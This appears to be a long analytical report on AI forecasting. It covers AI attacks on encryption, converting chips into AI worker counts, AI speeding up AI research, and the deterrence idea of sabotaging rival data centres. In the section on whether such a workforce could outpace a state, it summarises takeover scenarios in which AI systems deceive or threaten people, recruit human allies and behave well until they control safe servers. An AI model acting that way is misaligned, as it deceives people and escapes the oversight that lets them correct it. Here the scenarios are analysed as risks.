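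OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to take several years to replace their own encryption and now intend to finish within about seven months. How long the switch takes apparently depends a lot on priorities, at least for companies with skilled engineers and control of their own software. A hospital that has to wait for its suppliers can't shorten its schedule nearly as much.

### Whether to pause the research

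The NSA asked the companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to small teams that coordinate with the agency. It isn't publicly known which of them agreed. The best argument for a pause follows from Mosca's inequality. A new attack can reduce the time until encryption can be broken (Z) in a day, while reducing the time needed to replace it (Y) takes years. Once a method is found, it can also leak, and a spy could steal the model that found it.

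Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause by legitimate researchers would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses, and defenders would learn of them later. OpenAI and Anthropic cite her argument in their statement, which announces tighter security and restricted access but no pause. Both companies have an interest in continuing the research, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

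Other cryptographers want more testing. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, a member of the review panel, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because only failed attacks give a reason to trust it. Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Willison (2026) in July, thought the middle of a transition was the perfect time for AI to become good at attacking cryptography, since engineers are still choosing the replacements. Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan wants the companies to give academics access to their strongest models and to publish failed attacks too. He argues that uncertainty is itself harmful because it pushes people to abandon sound methods. The rumours of late November support his argument. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had left it to outsiders like him to reassure the public that its lattice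 results did not affect cryptocurrencies.

A pause by American companies would probably not hold others back for long. Two of these companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, and the Beijing group was already using AI to improve quantum attacks on RSA. Google's researchers withheld their elliptic-curve circuits in March 2026 and published only a proof that they worked, but by June another group had published a design that needed similar resources. A new mathematical idea may be harder to reproduce than a more efficient circuit, so the next secret could last longer than three months. Three months is almost half the time OpenAI and Anthropic need to replace their own encryption, but only about 3% of the time until the 2035 deadlines.

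## How many AI workers a stock of chips can run

Once a company has trained an AI model, it can copy the model freely, so the number of copies it can run depends mainly on how many chips it has. Forecasters convert a stock of chips into an equivalent number of human workers, and some argue that a workforce of millions could outpace any state. Estimates for the chips that OpenAI had in 2025 range from about 100,000 workers to 300 million. A bigger workforce finishes a job sooner only if it can divide the work. In 2026, dozens of AI agents spent 11 days on a computer-checked proof that mathematicians had expected to take years.

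### From chips to workers

The conversion divides what the chips can do by what one person's work would take:

workers = usable computing per second / (computing per token × tokens per second that match one person)

Computing here means operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A language model stores what it has learned as billions of numbers called parameters, and for each token it does about two operations with every parameter in use. A model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token. A chip that performs 240 trillion operations a second could run this model at 1,200 tokens a second. If matching one person's work took 100 tokens a second, the chip would do the work of 12 people at a time. Running all day, it would do the work of 36 people who each work eight hours.

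Outsiders have a fair idea of how many chips the big companies own, and manufacturers publish the chips' top speeds. But chips run far below top speed because they often wait for data from memory, and many companies keep the size of their models secret. The number of tokens needed to match one person's work is mostly a guess, and it varies from task to task.

An influential early version of the calculation appeared in 2022 in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky. He supposed that the first AI able to do any remote worker's job would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 operations to train and need 10^14 a second to run:

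10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of work

The computing used to train the system could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each. The number of copies the company's chips could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, they could run about 300 million. If it took 100 days, the company must have had more chips to do the same amount of computing, and could run nearly 1.2 billion copies at once.

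Both inputs were guesses about technology 14 years away. Karnofsky took them from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but set the cost of running a copy at a tenth of her central estimate. Her figure would have cut the total to 30 million. (He thought her central estimates as a whole would give more copies, because they also allow more computing for training.)

### Seven million workers

In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a day OpenAI could produce with GPT-5. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. Those 480,000 could do about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so they could produce 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

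Epoch AI checked this estimate against usage. ChatGPT sends about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for other companies' software that uses the model brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two methods and settled on 19 trillion.

Epoch AI then estimated the number of tokens in a person's workday, again in two ways. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make OpenAI's chips equal to 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a programming task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a workday takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the chips equal 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% chance that the true number lay between 400,000 and 300 million.

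The median implies about 2.7 million tokens per workday. Because the formula only multiplies and divides, an input that is wrong by a factor of ten makes the answer wrong by a factor of ten:

| Input | Epoch AI's range | Workers if the input were a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips | 0.8–1.4 million | 0.7 million |
| Share of top speed that chips reach | 5–30% | 0.7 million |
| Parameters in use | 50–300 billion | 70 million |
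| Tokens per workday | 0.24–8 million | 70 million |

If the model were ten times larger and also needed ten times as many tokens per workday, the chips could run only 70,000 workers. The number of chips is the input known most precisely, since its highest value is less than twice its lowest, while the highest value for tokens per workday is 33 times the lowest.

Older estimates often divided the chips' total computing power by that of a human brain, perhaps 10^15 operations a second, instead of counting tokens. By that method, OpenAI's chips equal about 116,000 brains running day and night, or 350,000 people working eight hours a day. Epoch AI rounds the first figure to 100,000 and says it is 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times as large.

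The 7 million figure also covers only the tasks that GPT-5 could do. Epoch AI stresses that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because people did many things that the model couldn't do, however much computing it used.

Longer tasks also reduce the number of workers, because chips have to read more from memory. To write each token, a chip reads the model's parameters and its stored notes on the earlier text, and longer texts need more notes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates what all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing in late 2025, could produce with a large open-weight model. They could write 20 billion tokens a second if each request included 8,000 tokens of text to read, but only 500 million if it included 128,000. At 2.7 million tokens per workday, that is enough for 640 million workers in the first case and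 16 million in the second. Agents on long projects keep rereading their history, so the lower number is probably the better estimate for research.

These errors are much smaller when measured in time. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run models grows 3.4-fold a year, doubling in just under seven months. At that rate, a tenfold error in the number of workers shifts the date when the world could run a given number of them by less than two years.

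### Many copies or fast ones

*Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks it could be only a year or two away, or considerably further. To show the danger, he imagines 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who can take ten mental actions for every one of ours.

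That is as much work as 500 million people do. At 2.7 million tokens per person per workday, it would take 15.6 billion tokens a second, nearly four-fifths of Epoch AI's estimate of the most those Nvidia chips could produce. By that estimate, the world already had enough chips for Amodei's country in late 2025, though no single company owned them all. With long texts, the country would need 31 times as many of these chips as existed.

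Chips work most efficiently when they serve hundreds of copies together, because one reading of the parameters serves every copy. Running fewer copies at a time makes each one faster but lowers the total output. Epoch AI assumes that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second. At 35 tokens a second, the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 uses on a task that takes a person an hour would take between 48 minutes and eight hours. Finishing in six minutes, ten times as fast as the person, would require 280 to 2,800 tokens a second.

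Some tasks need far fewer tokens than the time people spend on them would suggest. GPT-5.5 took about ten minutes to do a hacking task for which AISI allows an expert 12 hours. AI can already do some tasks 10 to 100 times as fast as people, but no chip or model has that advantage across all tasks.

### Eleven days for Fermat

Two finished projects show how long large tasks take with AI workers. The first was rewriting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians began rewriting it in Lean in 2024 and expected to need years. In 2026 dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, according to Anthropic. They proved 30,300 smaller theorems, used 29,500 of them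 and wrote 13 million lines of code.

The agents wrote about six billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips produced that many every 27 seconds in 2025, so the supply of tokens can't explain why the job took 11 days. If there were 50 agents, each wrote about 126 tokens a second and finished a theorem every 26 minutes on average. One agent working at that speed would have needed a year and a half to do the whole job.

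More agents would probably have finished sooner, but only up to a point, because many of the theorems depend on earlier ones. If the longest chain of dependent theorems had 200 steps and each took 26 minutes, the work would have taken at least 3.6 days with any number of agents.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. The project succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform built by DAPLab (2026) at Columbia University and its collaborators. Prove2Me maps which theorems depend on which, so an agent can see what to prove next. It also stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, so once a statement is settled, one agent can use the theorem while another is still proving it.

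The job also divides well because Lean accepts or rejects each proof automatically, so one agent's mistake doesn't spread and nobody has to read 13 million lines. The agents had a known argument to follow, a simplified version of Wiles's. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* notes that this was verification, not discovery, and calls verification the easier half.

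The second project was much larger by page count. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. According to Scientific American, its proof runs to about 15,000 pages, or closer to 10,000 by some estimates, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents directed by its staff had produced a computer-checked version of the proof in 24 days. They also found errors in the published articles, most of them minor.

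Wiles's paper has 129 pages, so the second proof is over 100 times as long, yet it took only about twice as much time. The comparison is rough, because Wiles relied on a lot of earlier mathematics that the agents also had to prove. Still, it suggests that length adds little time when the parts are independent and a machine can check them.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

AI research is harder to divide among many workers, because researchers have to decide what to try, wait for experiments and judge unclear results. It is also the job that matters most to forecasters, because AI systems that do it well could build still better ones.

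METR introduced time horizons, the measure that AISI also uses for hacking, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The best models could then do hour-long tasks about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. At that rate, even a tenfold error in task length shifts the date of a given ability by only a year.

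Records of real work are less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that by August its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The median researcher was using over $600 of computing a day at list prices. Epoch AI estimated that an hour-long programming task cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, so $600 would buy at least seven extra workdays of programming every day. OpenAI reported no such gain in the pace of research and expects progress to rise more slowly than the use of agents.

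A later edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents finished tasks on their own. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on the two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate at least doubled in seven months. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them.

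Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such records to argue that the benchmarks mislead. He calculates that agents achieve 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap arises because benchmarks need tasks with clear answers, and because an expert who knows a project may finish in a tenth of the time that METR's testers need. A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's rate. Naam's stronger objection is that the length of real tasks agents could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark estimates did.

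The best evidence of faster research comes from Anthropic. METR investigated the company for 11 weeks, with access to internal data, before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster.

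Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true and AI had doubled the pace of research, then by Amdahl's law, AI would have left 45% of the work no faster. Speeding up the rest without limit would raise the pace to only 2.2 times the old one. But METR saw no sign of such a limit. The staff probably overestimated their gains, and the index, which covers a whole year, didn't yet fully reflect their newest tools. A few months earlier, with an older model, they had estimated a gain half as large.

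Kwa, a METR researcher, makes a similar argument about coding, though some of his colleagues disagree. If half of a researcher's time goes to other work that must keep pace with the coding, even instant coding can only double the output. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to tell exactly how much.

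Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI speeds up its own development. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) says the company reported no significant speed-up in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company credited its newest model's unusually high score to more computing and investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The lab may have changed quickly, or Kavukcuoglu may have been less precise than the October report.

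The difference between the companies may also reflect their different starting points. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with its rivals, and cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. These explanations don't contradict METR outright, since money also buys staff, data and experiments, but they make a twofold speed-up at one company weak evidence about the whole industry.

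The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was more convinced. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every author expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research, so the forecast depends heavily on how that speed-up continues.

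### Could such a workforce outpace a state?

Karnofsky's argument doesn't require AI that is cleverer than people. Hundreds of millions of copies with the skills of good scientists, programmers and traders could earn money, rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip. He compares them to a large, hostile and growing population on another planet that can reach Earth only through the internet. Amodei thinks his country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. He also thinks it could give dominant power to a government or company that controlled it.

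AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. About 620,000 of OpenAI's 1.1 million chips were for training and experiments. If all 7 million of Epoch AI's digital workers did research, about 11 of them would share each of those chips. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, and if they all shared the same 620,000 chips, each would have about 62. A company can shift chips from running workers to running experiments, but it can then run fewer workers.

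A METR experiment described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* shows that research progress can be expensive. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and METR estimated that each further 1% of speed costs about $2,500 of human work. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each in computing and running costs. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, while people would have gained about 4% for the same money. AI was better value only at small budgets, $3,300 at most, though newer models may do better.

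Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks Anthropic's twofold speed-up rules out the strictest version of this reply, because extra labour evidently helped without a matching rise in computing. He still thinks a shortage of computing could slow progress later. Some methods may also work only in very large models, so small experiments would not reveal them no matter how many researchers ran them.

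Critical paths limit AI research less than it might seem. A new model can't help build the next one until its own training ends, but Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At one model every month or two, a lab could complete six to twelve rounds of improvement a year. Weapons take far longer. A million AI engineers could redesign a missile to avoid scarce rocket motors, but they would still have to wait years for the first new missile.

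Amodei concedes that the physical world may limit his AI geniuses. He answers the objection that they have no bodies by saying they could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or design robots (whose factories take time to build). He adds that people already do a great deal for others they have never met. Karnofsky likewise expects AI systems to recruit human allies through payment, deception or threats. These allies could do physical work for the AI systems, but only at human speed.

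The AI workforce would therefore have its greatest advantage in digital work that is easy to check. An attack on encryption needs no factory, and OpenAI and Anthropic expect to need about seven months to replace their own encryption. Millions of fast AI workers could plausibly finish such an attack before a government had agreed on a response. They would still have to wait for physical deliveries, like everyone else, to hold territory or supply an army.

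The government could shut the AI systems down during that wait. Karnofsky accepts that people could switch off or attack the few places where most of the chips are, so he expects hostile AI systems to behave well until they have servers somewhere safe. His scenario requires them to rent buildings, buy chips and draw power for months without anyone working out who the customer was.

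## Destroying data centres to delay a rival's AI

A government can shut down an AI system it fears at home, but to stop a rival state's system it may have to attack the data centres that run it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten such attacks to stop one another from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. How strong the threat is depends partly on how long an attack would delay the rival. In a 2026 model, even very large attacks cause a delay of only a few years, because countries add computing so quickly that they soon replace what they lose.

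Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would launch its nuclear weapons because the other could still strike back. Under MAIM, however, a state would sabotage a dangerous project before it finished, instead of retaliating afterwards, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

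The argument for threatening a rival's data centres is that a country with the only superintelligence might design weapons that defeat even a nuclear-armed rival, and that no promise of good behaviour would reassure the others. The chips that AI needs sit in huge, hot buildings that are hard to hide or put underground. A worried state could begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and finally use missiles. If everyone expects this, each side has a reason not to race for superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed bombing data centres in 2023 as a way to enforce an international ban, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025) by MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent superintelligence altogether.

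### How quickly the chips come back

Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every D months and an attack destroys a share f of it. If builders finish all the new data centres they had planned, on schedule, then t months later the stock, as a multiple of what it was before the attack, is

stock = 2^(t/D) − f

The first term is the stock the country would have had without the attack. The second is the loss, which stays the same size while everything around it grows. The stock is back to its old level when 2^(t/D) equals 1 + f, so

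recovery time = D × log2(1 + f)

If a country's computing stock doubles every D months, recovering from the loss of half its chips takes 0.58 D, recovering from a 90% loss takes 0.93 D, and recovering from a total loss takes D. Epoch AI estimates the doubling time at just under seven months, so a country would recover from a 90% loss in a little over six months. Missile stocks take years to recover because factories add only a fraction of the stock each year, whereas AI companies add as much computing power in one doubling time as they had built in all the years before.

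The result changes completely if chip production stops as well. The stock then stays at 1 − f and never recovers.

But an attacker usually wants to delay a future AI system, which may need more chips than the country has today. If the system needs M times the present stock, destroying a share f of that stock delays it by D × log2(1 + f/M). Destroying 90% of today's chips delays a system that needs four times as many by only two months, because the lost chips would have made up less than a quarter of the total by then. The table compares this attack with one that cuts the supply of new chips to a tenth of the planned number, assuming the same doubling time.

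| Attack | System needs only the chips already installed | System needs four times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy 90% of installed chips | 6 months | 2 months |
| Cut chip production by 90% | No delay | 20 months |
| Both | 23 months | 23 months |

Attacking production gains far more time than attacking data centres, but only while the rival still needs chips it doesn't have. Attacking both gains the same amount of time whether it happens early or late, because the rival then always has a tenth of the chips it had planned, and growing tenfold takes 3.3 doublings. These figures cover only chips and assume the AI system appears as soon as the rival has enough.

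### What the model adds

The 2026 model accounts for better software by measuring progress in "effective computing", which counts an improved algorithm as if it were extra chips. If a new method needs half as many operations for the same result, effective computing doubles. The model uses two milestones from the AI Futures Project: AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, and superintelligence. It assigns each milestone an amount of effective computing and calculates when the United States or China would reach it.

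The analysis combines Romeo Dean's forecast of the world's AI chips with Epoch AI's data on who owns them. China's share starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the attack, as restrictions on chip imports and on renting foreign computers take effect. The AI Futures Project's model of software progress determines how fast algorithms improve. Researchers need chips for experiments, so an attack also slows software progress. To estimate the delay, the analysis removes the destroyed chips, runs the forecast again and compares the dates with and without the attack.

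Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's present computing in a single attack barely delays its AI. Attacking chip production causes a peak delay almost ten times as long, much as in the table, but it works best early on. By the time anyone has clear evidence of dangerously powerful AI, most of the chips the country needs are already installed, so the effect is mostly gone. Attacking both installed chips and chip production adds little to the peak delay but stays effective for longer.

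The most extreme case is a lasting campaign that also destroys 90% of the new computing every month. Of every hundred chips the country would have added, factories make only ten, and one of those survives. The country would need almost four years to regain its old stock by the chip formula alone. Yet in the model, no attack that begins in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years. Part of the difference presumably comes from software, since researchers can keep improving algorithms with the chips they have left. Algorithms would have to become ten times as efficient to make up for a 90% loss without any new chips. If efficiency doubled every nine months, that would take two and a half years.

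The model's author estimates the overall delay at very roughly one to five years. An attacker who wants the longer delays has to act before there is good evidence of a threat and hit dozens of sites in a country that may have nuclear weapons. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, the period when attacking chip production would be most effective may end soon.

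### Giving the surviving chips to one laboratory

In the model, the government of a country under attack may also take 90% of the surviving computing power, and 90% of any built later, and give it to the leading AI company. The company then stops serving customers and uses all of it for research.

Giving the leading company most of the surviving chips can offset much of an attack's damage to its research. Suppose the company has 20% of the country's AI computing and spends 37% of that share on customers, leaving 12.6% of the national total for research. If an attack destroys 90% of the country's chips and the company gets nine-tenths of the remainder for research, it has 9% of the original total, or 71% of its old research computing. If the attack destroys only half the chips, the same arrangement gives the company 45% of the original total, more than three times what it had for research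 before.

In the model, centralising the chips cancels most of the delay from a combined attack on data centres and chip production. After a smaller attack, such as one on chip production alone, the leading company can end up ahead of schedule. A blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips for US companies, could have this effect if it frightened the US government into taking over American computing.

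This result depends on what the government would have done without an attack. If it would have given one company all the chips anyway, the attack still causes the full delay. Centralising also takes chips away from every other business that rents them, including the other AI companies whose ideas the leader might have copied. A government would probably accept that in a war, but the model assumes it would centralise the chips within the same month, and it may not move that fast.

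### The Gulf data centres

The Iran war gave the first real evidence of how long damaged data centres take to recover. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near one in Bahrain. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and the power supply, and water used to fight the fires did more damage. The disruption was local and limited. Amazon had 39 regions worldwide, three of them in the Middle East, and told customers there to move their work elsewhere.

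Six months later, Amazon still could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three zones in the Emirates. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reported that one Bahrain zone was damaged in March, and that most customers there had moved before a second failed in April and the whole region went down. Amazon planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the company gave no date for a full recovery and that the Emirates were considering underground data centres.

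This is consistent with the formula, which has a country recovering from a 90% loss in six months, because the formula counts new construction elsewhere, and Amazon had plenty of that. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026, or about $600 million a day. At that rate, Amazon spends the price of a billion-dollar data centre in less than two days. A company can therefore lose a site for good and still end the year with more computing than it had at the start.

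The Gulf strikes don't show what would happen if a country lost most of its computing at once. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that losing several data centres in one zone could leave too little capacity to handle the work. If an attack destroyed 90% of a country's data centres, users there couldn't simply move their work to another one nearby.

### Power, people and money

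The formula and the model both assume that construction continues as planned. Any stoppage adds its full length to the delay. A country that lost 90% of its chips and then needed six months to restore electricity and clear the damage would take about a year to recover, instead of about six months.

The model doesn't include damage to power supplies or harm to staff, so it probably underestimates the effect of a broad attack. In Iran, the killing of key nuclear scientists may have set back work on a bomb in a way that counting centrifuges doesn't capture. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks that nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could wreck the electricity grid and electronics over a wide area, delaying AI by years. But such an attack would be an act of nuclear war, so it would make little sense as a way to avoid one.

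Money could also run out, because investors and insurers might refuse to back data centres that are likely to become targets. The model assumes that the country keeps to its original building plans at any cost, with the government paying if necessary. That seems plausible for a state that believes its survival depends on AI. A state less convinced of this might abandon the project as too expensive after even a modest attack.

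The forecasts behind the model are not independent, because the milestones and the model of software progress both come from the AI Futures Project, and Dean co-wrote its "AI 2027" scenario. If the forecasts overestimate how fast computing grows, the model underestimates the delay, since recovery time is proportional to the doubling time, D. A country whose chips doubled every 14 months instead of every seven would take twice as long to recover. The delay would be shorter if AI sped up its own development more than the model assumes.

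*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a rougher conversion, in which ten times as much computing gives a lead of one to two years. Destroying 90% of a country's chips would leave it with a tenth of its computing and so set it back one to two years, if the shortfall lasted. That agrees well with the 23 months in the table. The United States has about ten times as much AI computing as China, so destroying 90% of American computing would leave the two countries roughly equal until new American data centres restored the lead.

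Cyberattacks are cheaper and less likely to start a war, but no comparable model exists for them. MIRI doubts that they could do more than slow a rival. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. Developers watch the training of a large model closely and save copies as they go, so if a saboteur corrupts it, they may lose only the work done since the last good copy. In the war games that MIRI's essay describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, slowing them but never stopping them.

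### Would a delay deter anyone?

Critics doubt that the prospect of a delay would stop a government that expects superintelligence to decide who dominates the world. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, who point out that a country that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, just as it would in an attack. It might as well continue and hope that the threat is a bluff. MIRI similarly argues that the threat of delay is too weak, so the attacker would have to threaten things unrelated to AI. That would make the threat stronger but much more dangerous.

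Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the rival races on. The rival would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres, which would slow its research. It might also avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings, everyone would know what it intended. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would race at all costs once it expected an attack in response.

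The critics also seem to underrate how much a short delay could hurt the leader. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in AI. If that is right, a six-month delay would erase the United States' whole lead. It would still get superintelligence eventually, but not alone, and MAIM's proponents are worried about one country having it alone. However, losing that lead would also give the United States a strong motive to retaliate against Chinese data centres, and in the model a Chinese attack that provokes an equal response leaves China further behind than before.

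A threat also has to be tied to something the other side can recognise. Wildeford and Delaney note that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, so a country can keep taking steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. They expect such systems to need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. But the share of AI research that people do is falling gradually, and there is no obvious percentage at which a rival should attack. In October, Google DeepMind still needed people for about 88% of its code changes.

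Rivals would also need to know that percentage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than Hendrycks and colleagues admit in their MAIM proposal. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have never specified how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no one has shut down the country's power grid.

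That example also suggests that an attack on American AI could lead to nuclear war, so leaders might never order one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that sabotage has mostly happened in wartime and asks whether governments could develop the methods quickly enough, or keep using them.

Delaney puts numbers on the whole chain. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would respond with attacks that cost American AI at least six months, and then another 60% that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war:

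0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = about 25%

These are one researcher's guesses, and he acknowledges that the steps influence one another. For example, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. Still, the calculation shows that MAIM can fail at several steps even if each one seems more likely than not.

### Is the time worth the risk?

Even if an attack works, the time it buys may not be worth the danger. A simple test compares two risks:

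chance of AI catastrophe avoided × harm of that catastrophe > added chance of war × harm of that war

Suppose a two-year delay would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by ten percentage points, and the attack would raise the chance of nuclear war by five. The attack then makes sense only if nuclear war would be less than twice as bad as the AI catastrophe. People who think researchers urgently need more time to make superintelligence safe will expect the delay to reduce the risk of catastrophe by much more. Delaney adds that people also disagree about whether a future shared with China would be better or worse than one dominated by the United States.

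The test also depends on what happens during the delay. A country that has just lost its data centres to a foreign attack would probably rebuild them in protected military sites, keep its work secret and give priority to AI that could defend it. Researchers would have more time to make AI safe, but they would be working in worse conditions. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), two contributors disagree about whether slower progress is safer. Sarah Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to powerful AI, so in her view a two-year delay might prolong the risk. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is the speed of the race, which makes companies and countries cut corners on safety.

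James Fearon, in the same collection, questions the reason for attacking. He argues that AI won't let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, partly because no one could test such an attack beforehand. A rival with nuclear weapons would therefore survive even if it came second in the AI race. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack anyway.

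Critics have proposed several alternatives. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. In the strike model, limiting the supply of chips early delays AI the most, which is one reason to favour an earlier line. But an earlier line would also mean giving up many of the benefits of advanced AI, and states would have to agree to it long before the danger was obvious. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint to threats of preventive war.

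*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow AI down. This conflicts directly with MAIM, under which countries should not protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals can't stop them. Resilience makes an attack less tempting because the delay would be shorter, but it also removes one of the few ways to stop a reckless project.

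Hendrycks and Khoja want the standoff to hold for some years, until states can agree on inspections and ways to check how rivals use their chips. They don't expect it to last for decades. Threats might push governments towards such an agreement, but carrying them out could make it impossible. The bombing of Iran's enrichment plants delayed its nuclear programme by months, but inspectors lost their access. A country whose data centres had just been destroyed would also have little reason to show anyone the new ones.

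## Robot factories and self-replicating machines

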